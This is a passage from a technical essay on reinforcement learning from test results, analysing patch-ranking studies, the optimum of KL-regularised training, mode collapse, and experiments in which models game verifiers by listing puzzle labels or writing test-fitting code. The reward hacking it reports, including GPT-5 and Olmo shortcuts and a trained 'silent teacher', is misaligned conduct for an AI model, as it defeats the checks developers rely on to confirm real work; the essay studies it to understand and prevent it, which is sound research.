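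The +0.25 score may not reflect the added check, which prevents the crash. In the developer's version, the entropy of the changed line falls from 1.59 to 1.34, a difference of 0.25, so the whole score seems to come from replacing `getRenderer()` with `r` in that line.

The larger experiment used 1,290 plausible patches for 197 Defects4J bugs, with exactly one correct patch per bug. Yang and colleagues compared entropy-delta with two other rankings. *Fault localization* ranks patches by how strongly the test results suggest that the code they change is faulty. Shibboleth, a specialized patch ranker, uses the similarity between the original and patched code and the coverage of passing tests.

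| Ranking | Correct patch ranked first | Correct patch in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Fault localization | 36 of 197 (18%) | 92 (47%) |
| Shibboleth | 85 (43%) | 130 (66%) |
| Entropy-delta | 127 (64%) | 165 (84%) |

The paper's headline figure, a 49% improvement over Shibboleth, is the increase from 85 to 127, a gain of 21 percentage points. The paper gives no figure for random choice, but every bug has at least one wrong plausible patch, so a random choice would be correct at most half the time, or for about 98 bugs. Entropy-delta's 127 is higher, so on these patches the score does carry information about correctness.

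A second experiment is less convincing. Yang and colleagues classified 2,147 plausible patches as correct if entropy-delta was positive and as wrong if it was negative. They report a precision of 90%, compared with 76% for Panther, a trained classifier. Precision depends heavily on the share of patches that are correct. That share can be calculated from the other reported figures, because accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and wrong patches, weighted by their shares. The figures for entropy-delta imply that 82% of the patches were correct, while those for Panther imply 56%. Either the two methods were not scored on the same patches or some of the figures are wrong. If 82% is right, labelling every patch correct would have been 82% accurate, compared with 73.5% for entropy-delta.

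### Were the correct patches in the training data?

The fixes for Defects4J bugs have been public for years, so they may be in a model's pretraining data. The wrong patches mostly come from repair tools and are much less likely to be there. A model could therefore assign the correct patch a low surprisal because it has memorized the fixed file, even if it has no general preference for correct code. For Chart-4, Yang and colleagues note that GPT-4 fixed the bug and also named the commit in which the developer had fixed it.

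They argue that leakage is less of a problem for entropy-delta because the patches it ranks are not available online. This is reasonable for the wrong patches but not for a correct patch that is identical to the developer's. They describe the 1,290 patches as the output of seven repair tools, but also say that the 197 bugs each have a developer fix along with plausible but incorrect patches. Since there is exactly one correct patch per bug, some or all of the correct patches are probably the developers' own. Tools running freely produce a more varied mixture of correct and wrong patches. In the collection from ten traditional tools, one bug has 9 correct patches and 73 wrong ones, while another has 5 correct and 1 wrong.

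If the correct patches are the developers' own, the experiment has another weakness, even without leakage. A model trained on human code might assign them higher likelihood because people wrote them and tools wrote the alternatives. This would still be a naturalness prior, but it would help little in choosing between two programs written by the same model.

Xia and colleagues checked for leakage in the models whose training data they could search. These models fixed 128 bugs. For 48 of them, the only correct patch matched the developer's, and Xia and colleagues found 20 of those patches in the training data. Exact memorization therefore can't explain most of the successful repairs. But the check doesn't measure how much leakage lowered the patches' surprisal. It also excluded InCoder, which Yang and colleagues later used for entropy-delta, because its training data was not available.

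Exact matches with the developer's fix are common in newer data too. Nafis studied an archive of patches from 14 model configurations, including GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA. Of the 1,544 patches labeled correct in the archive, 1,305 got that label because they match the developer's fix. Many fixes are short, so a model can arrive at the same code without having seen it, but Nafis also warns that the models may have memorized some of the fixes.

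### Independent tests

Williams and colleagues tested entropy-delta on their two collections, along with four other methods for detecting overfitting. Each method had to classify every patch as correct or wrong. These are the results for entropy-delta:

| Source of patches | Share that are correct | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten traditional tools | 16% | 54% | 49% |
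| RepairLLaMA | 37% | 79% | 23% |

On the traditional tools' patches, entropy-delta did about as well as tossing a coin, which would accept half of the correct patches and reject half of the wrong ones. On RepairLLaMA's patches, it accepted most of the correct patches and 77% of the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because patches written by language models look more natural than those from older tools.

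The RepairLLaMA result matters more for the naturalness prior. When a developer samples programs from a language model or trains one by reinforcement learning, the model writes both the right and the wrong programs. The wrong ones will often be fluent, and other models with similar training data will tend to assign them high probability too.

Williams and colleagues mainly conclude that these methods rarely save a developer any work compared with inspecting patches at random. They counted how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding a correct patch. On the traditional tools' patches, random inspection required no more inspections than entropy-delta for 32 of 45 bugs (71%). That figure understates how well entropy-delta did, because every patch was correct for 16 of the 45 bugs, so no method could beat random choice. Of the other 29 bugs, entropy-delta required fewer inspections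 for 13, the same number for 7, and more for 9, including 5 for which it rejected every correct patch.

The number of patches a developer would inspect sometimes differed greatly between entropy-delta and random selection. For Math-80, which had one correct patch among 48, the developer would inspect 8 with entropy-delta and 46 at random. For Math-33, which had 3 correct patches among 100, the developer would inspect 96 with entropy-delta and 63 at random. For Chart-4, entropy-delta accepted at least one correct patch and rejected the only wrong one, which is consistent with the example.

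The inspection count also uses only the sign of each patch's entropy-delta, so it doesn't reflect how the patches rank. It is calculated as if the developer inspects every wrong patch with a positive score before finding a correct one. A correct patch with a score of −0.1 counts as rejected, even if every other patch for that bug scores below −1. The study is therefore good evidence against using zero as a threshold, but weaker evidence against ranking each bug's patches by entropy-delta.

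Some of the labels are uncertain as well. Nafis found that 79 RepairLLaMA patches in this benchmark were labelled as overfitting without review, because a reviewer had already found another patch for the same bug to be correct. If some of the 79 are correct, the share of wrong patches that entropy-delta rejected could be higher or lower than 23%. But whatever the right labels are, random inspection still matched or beat each of the five methods for at least 85.7% of the bugs that had a correct patch.

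Whether a patch is correct is partly a matter of judgement. When Nafis and a second reviewer applied a strict rule to 30 patches that earlier reviewers had accepted, they rejected 13. Several of the rejected patches differed from the developer's fix only in the text of an error message or the order of a decimal calculation.

Nafis also tested using likelihood to choose one patch for each of 488 bugs from the archive's 55,466 candidates. Most of these candidates fail the tests, and the methods had to choose without running the tests. The table shows how many percentage points each method was behind a selector trained on data such as which models had produced each patch. The ranges cover every possible outcome for the patches whose correctness is unknown.

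| Method of choosing | Points behind the trained selector |
|---|---|
| Naturalness under a 1.5-billion-parameter code model | 10.9 to 12.9 |
| Entropy-delta under the same model | 11.3 to 12.7 |
| Random choice | 12.5 to 14.7 |

Naturalness was therefore somewhere between 0.4 percentage points worse and 3.9 points better than random choice, and entropy-delta was somewhere between 0.2 points worse and 3.4 points better. The model is small, but these gains are similar to the average of about 2.5 points in the earlier ranking experiments.

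Choosing the patch that most configurations had written worked better, as voting did in code generation. But this method often picked an unchanged copy of the buggy code, which can't be a fix. When such copies were excluded, the trained selector's guaranteed lead over this method was under 3 points, while its guaranteed leads over naturalness and entropy-delta were still above 8 points.

### Do the wrong patches store test answers?

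Yang and colleagues don't classify the wrong patches, but how the tools produce them suggests that few contain stored answers. Template tools like TBar mostly apply patterns from human fixes, such as adding a null check. The prompts Xia and colleagues used contained the buggy code and sometimes examples of other repairs, but not the tests, so the models had no test answers to copy.

The earlier token counts suggest that likelihood should work best against stored answers when the tests are hidden. Repair benchmarks probably contain few patches that store answers, so entropy-delta's poor results don't show that likelihood would fail to reject such patches. None of these repair studies compares the likelihood of a hard-coded solution with that of a general solution to the same task.

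The size of the changes also limits the comparison. A patch often changes one line, so its score depends on a handful of tokens in otherwise identical code. Replacing a general program with a lookup table changes far more. The repair results are therefore most relevant to a model that writes nearly correct code and then adds a condition to pass the last test, and less relevant to one that writes a table from the start.

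### Wrong programs that look natural

These studies test whether likelihood can reject a wrong program that a competent programmer might have written. There is little reason to expect it to do this well, because likelihood measures how well code fits its context, and wrong code can fit as well as correct code.

The arithmetic formula, for example, has 19 tokens after `return` if each number is one token. Suppose the model gives the first `n` a probability of 0.05, because a digit-sum function more often starts with `sum`, then gives `//` 0.5, `1000` 0.2, and each of the other 16 tokens 0.95. The formula's surprisal is then about 6.1 nats, compared with 4.1 nats for the general program in the earlier illustration, so the general program is about seven times as probable.

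Suppose another function in the same file splits four-digit account codes into their digits with the same expression. The model can copy it, so the probability it assigns might rise to 0.3 for the first `n` and 0.95 for each of the remaining tokens. The formula's surprisal then falls to about 2.1 nats, which makes it about seven times as probable as the general program, although it is just as wrong as before. Copying also explains the low entropy of the error message in Netty.

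Yang and colleagues point out that a model may prefer a subtly wrong solution in several readable lines to a correct one in a single difficult line, because the readable version has lower surprisal per token. They conclude that judging correctness requires information beyond the surrounding code, such as tests and the developer's intent.

Adding a description of the task could lower the formula's likelihood. If a comment says that n can be any non-negative whole number, a good model should assign a lower likelihood to an expression that stops at the thousands digit. But the comment only helps if it mentions the property that the wrong program lacks, and if the model uses that information when predicting the code. Otherwise, the formula can still get a high likelihood because it is a common way to add up four digits.

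## What should reinforcement learning with a KL penalty do to the prior, in theory?

The evidence so far comes from sampling from models, or ranking their programs, without changing the models' probabilities. Reinforcement learning does change them. When training includes a KL penalty, the distribution that would maximize its objective has an exact formula. That distribution keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among passing programs, whether or not they favour general code.

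### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(x) be the probability of program x under the model in training, π_ref(x) its probability under the reference model, and r(x) its reward. KL-regularised reinforcement learning maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

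Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximizing this objective amounts to a Bayesian update of the reference model. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The denominator inside the logarithm isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into one:

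$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or a test suite. Fan also warns that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective.

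A reasoning model writes a long reasoning text before its program, and the penalty covers that text too. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the identity for complete outputs, including the reasoning. If the reward depends only on the program, the formula keeps its form when we sum π* over all the reasoning texts that lead to the same program. It also keeps its form when we sum over general programs that differ only in their variable names.

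For any two programs x and y, Z cancels out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, any two passing programs have the same reward, so the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference model for every β above zero. A smaller β only moves probability from failing programs to passing ones. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the Bayesian posterior given that the program passes, with the reference model as the prior.

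### An easy task and a hard task

In each of two hypothetical tasks, only one general program and one test-fitting program pass. At β = 0.1, the factor for a passing program is e¹⁰, about 22,000.

| Program | Easy task: reference | Easy task: optimum | Hard task: reference | Hard task: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2% | 98.8% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Test-fitting | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 95.6% |
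| Failing | 97.98% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 4.3% |

In both tasks, training preserves the prior's ratio between the probabilities of the general program and the test-fitting one. The general program stays 100 times as probable as the test-fitting one in the easy task, and the test-fitting program stays 1,000 times as probable as the general one in the hard task. After training on the hard task, the model nearly always writes test-fitting code, although the reference model did so only once in 1,000 attempts.

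Changing β doesn't make the general program more likely than the test-fitting one in the hard task. At β = 0.02, the test-fitting program has 99.9% of the probability and the general one still has 0.1%. At β = 0.2, the test-fitting program falls to 13% and the general program to about 0.01%, while failing programs make up the other 87%. A stronger penalty reduces test-fitting here only by making the model fail more often. It also lowers the general program's probability in the easy task, to 75%.

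So the optimum favours general code only as strongly as the reference model does on the training prompt. If the prompt contains the tests, that preference may be modest, as in the illustrative digit-sum figures, where the general program was only about six times as probable as the dictionary. The penalty also preserves any shift towards test-fitting from instruction tuning. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), on a related training method, describes the optimum of such an objective as "a finite local target, not a good one".

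### How much improbability a reward can offset

A passing program has the same probability at the optimum as a failing one if its surprisal under the reference model is exactly 1/β nats higher. A reward of 1 therefore offsets 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.02. Fifty nats is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in probability. If the reference model passes with probability P, the pass rate at the optimum is

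$$\frac{P\,e^{1/\beta}}{P\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - P}$$

At β = 0.1, the optimum passes half the time even if the reference model passes only once in 22,000 attempts.

This exchange rate determines how well the improbability of the test answers protects against a lookup table. When the tests are hidden, the digits of the digit-sum dictionary alone have a surprisal of about 32 nats, which is more than a reward of 1 can offset at β = 0.1 but much less than it can offset at β = 0.02. However, the optimum includes programs that no training run would find. A model would write a program with a surprisal of 32 nats about once in 79 trillion attempts, so in practice it would never receive the reward it needs to learn to write that program.

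Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Rewarding a pass with 1 and a failure with −1, instead of 1 and 0, therefore doubles the log-odds added to passing over failing, from 1/β to 2/β. A reported value of β is hard to interpret without the reward scale.

The reward scale can also vary from task to task. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of programs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 16 programs pass, the gap between a pass and a failure becomes about 2. If only one passes, the gap is about 4. A rare success on a hard task therefore gets about twice the weight relative to the penalty. In the hard task above, that success is nearly always the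 test-fitting program.

The odds between two passing programs stay fixed only if their rewards are exactly equal. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, uses the same ratio formula to explain reward hacking. When a worse output gets a higher measured reward than a better one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the worse one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. Suppose the general program is slow and times out in one run out of 20, so that its average reward is 0.95, while the test-fitting program always gets 1. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds in favour of test-fitting by only 1.6. At β = 0.001, it adds 50 nats to the log-odds, and the reference model's preference for general code hardly matters.

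The same sensitivity makes a small penalty for test-fitting effective when β is small. To make the two programs equally probable in the hard task, a developer would have to lower the test-fitting program's reward by 0.69 at β = 0.1 but only by 0.14 at β = 0.02. Applying the penalty requires a check that can detect the test-fitting program, such as a few tests that aren't in the prompt.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current model, so each stage of training has its own optimum. If every stage reached its optimum exactly, the odds among passing programs would never change, and after K stages a reward of 1 would offset a log-probability gap of K/β nats under the original reference model. But if a stage changes those odds, the next stage's optimum preserves the new odds instead of the old ones.

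### Does the objective cause mode collapse?

A model has undergone *mode collapse* when it produces only a few of the good answers it could give. Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the solution. Maximizing reward alone puts all of the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, whereas the penalty gives the model a whole distribution to match. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this distribution is often concentrated on one kind of answer, so even a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a model whose answers have little diversity.

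They give two reasons, and both follow from the ratio formula. When β is small, slight differences in reward become large differences in probability. And when rewards are equal, as they usually are in RLVR, an answer that was rare under the reference model stays rare relative to the common ones, whatever the value of β. In the hard task, the general program is one of these rare answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this with a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that if the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does the optimum. This is true but a weak guarantee. In the hard task, the general program keeps a nonzero probability, but a user who samples ten programs from the optimum will still get no general program about 99% of the time. The two papers use the same formula for the optimum and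 differ mostly in what counts as a collapse.

A better reply to GX-Chen and colleagues is that, when the rewards are equal, the optimum is no more concentrated among passing programs than the reference model was. If a trained model's passing programs are less varied than the reference model's, the cause must therefore be unequal rewards, the algorithm's approximations or training that never reached the optimum. Concentration isn't necessarily bad for code either, and in the easy task it is what a user would want.

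In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which raises the reward of good answers that the reference model finds improbable, until all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. They report that it increases diversity without reducing quality in language models and in models that design molecules. But if "good" means passing the tests, MARA would remove the naturalness prior along with the concentration. In the hard task at β = 0.1, it would raise the general program's reward from 1 to 1.69 and its probability from 0.1% to about 49%. In the easy task, it would raise the test-fitting program's reward to 1.46 and its probability from 1% to about 50%. Whether MARA helps overall depends on which kind of task is more common in training and on how reliably the tests identify good answers.

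### Closeness to a model that imitates people

A more basic objection is that staying close to a model of human behaviour may not keep a system's behaviour human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, start from the fact that a system can be close in KL divergence to a model that closely approximates humans without being close to humans itself. Suppose programmers never store test answers, but a model that imitates them does so one time in 1,000 because it can't rule the behaviour out. The imitation model is still a very good approximation of the programmers. A trained model that behaves identically to the imitation model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the programmers, because it sometimes stores answers and they never do.

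Reinforcement learning can then amplify that small probability. Making a model always choose from a set of outputs requires a divergence of −log P nats from the reference model, where P is the probability the reference model gives that set. In the hard task, always writing the test-fitting program takes 6.9 nats, and always writing the general one takes 13.8. With the divergence limited to 10 nats, the model could write the test-fitting program every time but not the general one.

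Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Bayes' rule to weigh every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer, so the imitator gives it non-negligible weight. A system in training can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after the event while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The bound on this divergence doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly.

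They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The model in training played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The untuned Mixtral wrote the student's part and served as the reference model. The researchers capped the divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead of penalizing it. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The sentiment classifier scored this silence as neutral, which was apparently better than most of what the student would have said. Nearly all of the divergence came at the start, since after a few empty turns a language model would predict another one anyway.

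GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the untuned model better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total KL limit had at least as high a share of empty replies, so a low average divergence per token did not prevent them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this, so the trained model had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the reference model.

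The same thing can happen with a chain of special-case branches, where only the first few are surprising and each later one is easy to predict. The parallel is limited because the experiment used a sentiment score rather than tests, and because the silent teacher confirms only part of the theory, as the researchers acknowledge. Silence was simple and scored well, but the theorem's argument would require it to be simple because it scored well, which was not the case.

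The theorem also doesn't show that the high-reward policy is bad, only that a small KL divergence is enough to reach it. For pass/fail tests, the outcome depends on which passing program requires the least divergence. In the easy task, moving to general code takes 3.9 nats and moving to test-fitting code takes 8.5, so the penalty favours general code. Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence over total variation distance, another common measure, because under a finite KL limit, any output that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible. But they worry that a cautious imitator treats very little as impossible.

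They propose changing the reference model. A "pessimistic" imitator would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it, and would use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If one credible hypothesis gives zero probability to programmers storing answers for such a task, the imitator does too, and no reward can raise it. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Their objection is to optimizing reward on top of imitation, not to imitation itself. A later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), rejects several arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of people would be an extinction risk.

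*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where a few outputs get enormous scores by mistake. That result doesn't apply directly to pass/fail rewards, because a wrong program can't score more than 1.

### Training without a penalty

With β = 0, the objective is just the pass rate, and the formula for the optimum no longer applies because it divides by β. A model that always writes the general program and a model that always writes the dictionary both have a pass rate of 100%, and so does any mixture of the two. They all maximize the objective, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

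The simplest case is a model with one adjustable number z_i, called a logit, for each program i, and probabilities

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate ρ in very small steps. Each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \rho)$$

The factor π_i is there because a program that the model rarely writes has little effect on the average reward. For two passing programs i and j, both rewards are 1, and subtracting one rate from the other gives

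$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (\pi_i - \pi_j)(1-\rho)$$

Without a KL penalty, the more likely of the two passing programs becomes even more likely relative to the other as long as some programs fail. Training therefore exaggerates the prior instead of preserving it.

These equations also show how much the odds change. For a passing program, the rate of change of e^(−z_i) is −(1 − ρ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This rate is the same for every passing program, so the difference between e^(−z_j) and e^(−z_i) stays constant throughout training. If we treat everything else in the two example tasks as a single failing program, we can calculate the odds when the pass rate reaches 99%. In the easy task, the odds in favour of the general program rise from 100:1 to about 6,900:1. In the hard task, the odds in favour of the test-fitting program rise from 1,000:1 to about 314,000:1.

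*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general form of this equation and concludes that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable. It describes the growth of the odds as exponential, but for two passing programs the factor 1 − ρ shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%, which slows the growth. In the three-program example, the odds eventually grow only with about the square root of training time. The odds would grow without limit if training never stopped, but a real run ends at a finite ratio.

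In one of their experiments, a model moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for random behaviour. Their method, which divides each reward by how often the outcome appeared in the group, recovered all four. Like MARA, it is designed to give equally rewarded outcomes equal probability, so for code it would weaken a good prior as well as a bad one.

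When rewards are equal, any β above zero restores the reference odds exactly at the optimum, so Sinha and colleagues are too pessimistic when they say that a KL penalty merely opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. Their description fits training better. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, where the penalty has no gradient, so the first updates are the same as without a penalty. The penalty takes effect only after the odds have moved, and a run with a small β may end long before they are restored.

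### Parameters shared across tasks

A neural network doesn't have a separate logit for each program. It computes all of its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update for one task changes the probabilities in others. If training takes a small step of size η that rewards program x with weight A, the odds between two other programs i and j change by

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} \approx \eta A\;\nabla\log\pi(x)\cdot\big[\nabla\log\pi(i) - \nabla\log\pi(j)\big]$$

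where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Program x may belong to a different task from i and j. If the parameter changes that make x more probable also favour i over j, then i gains, even if it was the less probable of the two.

A small example shows how this can reverse the result for separate logits. Suppose a model with only two parameters trains on the easy and hard tasks together. One parameter adds to the general program's logit in both tasks, and the other adds to the test-fitting program's logit in both tasks. At the start, the gradient is about 0.0196 for the general parameter, almost all of it from the easy task, and about 0.0012 for the test-fitting parameter, mostly from the hard task. The general parameter grows so much faster that the general program ends up dominating in both tasks, even though it started out 1,000 times less probable than the test-fitting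 program in the hard task.

With 100 hard tasks for every easy one, the gradients are about 0.02 for the general parameter and 0.1 for the test-fitting parameter, which now grows faster. The model comes to favor test-fitting code on both tasks, including the easy one, where it originally preferred the general program 100 to 1. The mix of tasks can therefore matter more than the model's initial preference on any one of them.

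A broad tendency to write general code often won't be enough to solve the hard task, though the favourable case assumes it will be. A model that tries to compute the answer may get the algorithm wrong and receive no reward, while a table of answers copied from the prompt receives full reward. A tendency to store answers probably transfers between tasks more easily than the skill to solve them, because copying works much the same way in every task.

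### Small groups of samples

Exact gradients take every program into account, however improbable, but a real training step uses only the programs the model happens to write. Suppose the general program has a probability of 0.001 and the test-fitting one 0.05, and the algorithm samples groups of 16. The general program is absent from a group with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{16} \approx 0.98$$

while the test-fitting program appears at least once with probability

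$$1-(1-0.05)^{16} \approx 0.56$$

About 55% of groups contain the test-fitting program without the general one, compared with 0.7% for the reverse. The general program takes 63 groups on average to appear once. Even if the probabilities stayed fixed until then, the test-fitting program would have earned a reward in about 35 of those groups. In practice, each of those rewards makes the test-fitting program more probable and the general program relatively less probable.

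Chance can also favour the less probable program. If the general program has a probability of 2% and the test-fitting one 1%, about 24% of groups contain only the general program and 11% contain only the test-fitting one. So when a group contains just one of the two, it is the test-fitting program nearly a third of the time. If a few groups early in training contain only the test-fitting program, large enough updates could make it the more probable one, and the dynamics would then favour it.

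Larger groups reduce this luck, but they don't help a general program that starts out much less probable than the test-fitting one. With 1,000 samples instead of 16, a general program with a probability of 0.001 would appear in 63% of groups. In those groups it would typically appear once or twice, next to about 50 copies of the test-fitting program, and both programs would earn the same reward.

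## What happens to test-fitting when models are trained on test results?

Training on test results can raise the rate of test-fitting in two ways. It can change the model's preference, so that on a given task the model writes more test-fitting programs for every general one than before. Or it can act only as a filter, which makes failing programs rarer but doesn't change the ratio of test-fitting to general programs among those that pass. Training acts only as a filter at the optimum with a KL penalty if all passing programs receive the same reward.

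An overall rate of test-fitting can't show which of these happened. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard task, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 left the odds between the two passing programs unchanged in each task. But if a researcher samples equally from both tasks and pools the programs that pass, the test-fitting share rises from 6% before training to 49% afterwards. This is because almost all passing programs come from the easy task before training, and the model prefers general code there. After training, about half come from the hard task, where it prefers test-fitting code. To show that the preference changed, a researcher therefore has to compare programs from the same tasks before and after training, or look at tasks the model used to solve with general code.

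### Lists of labels instead of rules

The most direct evidence on test-fitting comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that captures the pattern behind the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The model writes its rule as a small logic program, and a checker runs it on the listed trains.

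Some models wrote `eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1).` and so on through the list. Like the digit-sum dictionary, this gives the right answer for every train in the puzzle and is useless for any other train. GPT-5 also wrote a version that looked like a rule, but its condition was that the train has one of several cars identified by name.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues use *isomorphic perturbation testing*. They rename every train and car in the puzzle, so that `train0` might become `t1`, but keep the colours and other attributes. Then they run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called `train0` any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on closed models.

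The test detects only answers that depend on names. A rule that identifies each eastbound train by an accidental combination of colour and length would pass both versions and still fail on new trains. The method also can't be applied directly to tasks like the digit sum, where replacing 38 with another number changes the right answer. For those tasks, the closest equivalent is to test the program on new inputs.

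The table shows results for some of the models on 1,000 puzzles. The hardest quarter has 250 puzzles, and "solved" means the answer passed after renaming.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Solved, hardest quarter | Shortcuts, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
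| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

All of the shortcuts came from models that had, or presumably had, RLVR. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. But these models also differ from the others in size, training data and how long they reason before answering, so the comparison can't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

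The results for GPT-5 mini suggest that the amount of reasoning matters a lot, because the same trained model produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort and 83 at high effort. A model that reasons for longer can check its rule against the listed trains, find that the rule fails, and fall back on a list. Nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were validly written and most were wrong, but none was a shortcut. GPT-4o may have a stronger preference for general rules, or it may not have noticed that its rules were wrong.

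The zero for Ministral is less informative than it looks, because only half of its answers were valid logic programs and nearly all of the valid ones were correct. It therefore rarely gave a valid answer on the puzzles where other models took shortcuts.

The Olmo models, whose training is public, had mixed results. Neither of the Olmo 3 models took any shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always lead to them. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of the same kind of training as Olmo 3 32B, took 13 shortcuts. Two of these were on the easiest puzzles, 99% of which Olmo 3 32B had solved. They may reflect a changed preference, but two puzzles out of 250 are very weak evidence.

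Helff and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with a version of Olmo 3 7B that had not yet gone through RLVR. They trained two copies on the puzzles for about 500 steps each, rewarding one for passing the ordinary check and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. Both runs used the default Olmo 3 configuration, and the paper doesn't state a KL coefficient.

With the ordinary check, answers earned about the same reward before and after renaming until step 250. After that, the reward before renaming kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. If every passing answer earns the full 10 points, about 35% of answers were shortcuts by then. With the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

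This is good evidence that the weaker check caused the shortcuts, although there was only one run of each kind. It is weaker evidence that training changed the model's preference between rules and lists. The reward for real rules levelled off but didn't fall, so the model apparently kept solving about as many puzzles properly and added lists on others. Training that only filtered the model's outputs could produce this pattern if the starting model almost never found the right rule for those puzzles but occasionally wrote a list. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how often the starting model wrote a rule for each puzzle and how often it wrote a list.

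### Weak tests that reward honest mistakes

Experiments with ordinary Python code give much clearer evidence of a filter. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B) on the same 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards. One was for passing the original MBPP tests, about 3 per task, and the other was for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Training used GRPO with groups of eight, 400 steps, no KL penalty and five random seeds for each reward. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses and thresholds before collecting the data.

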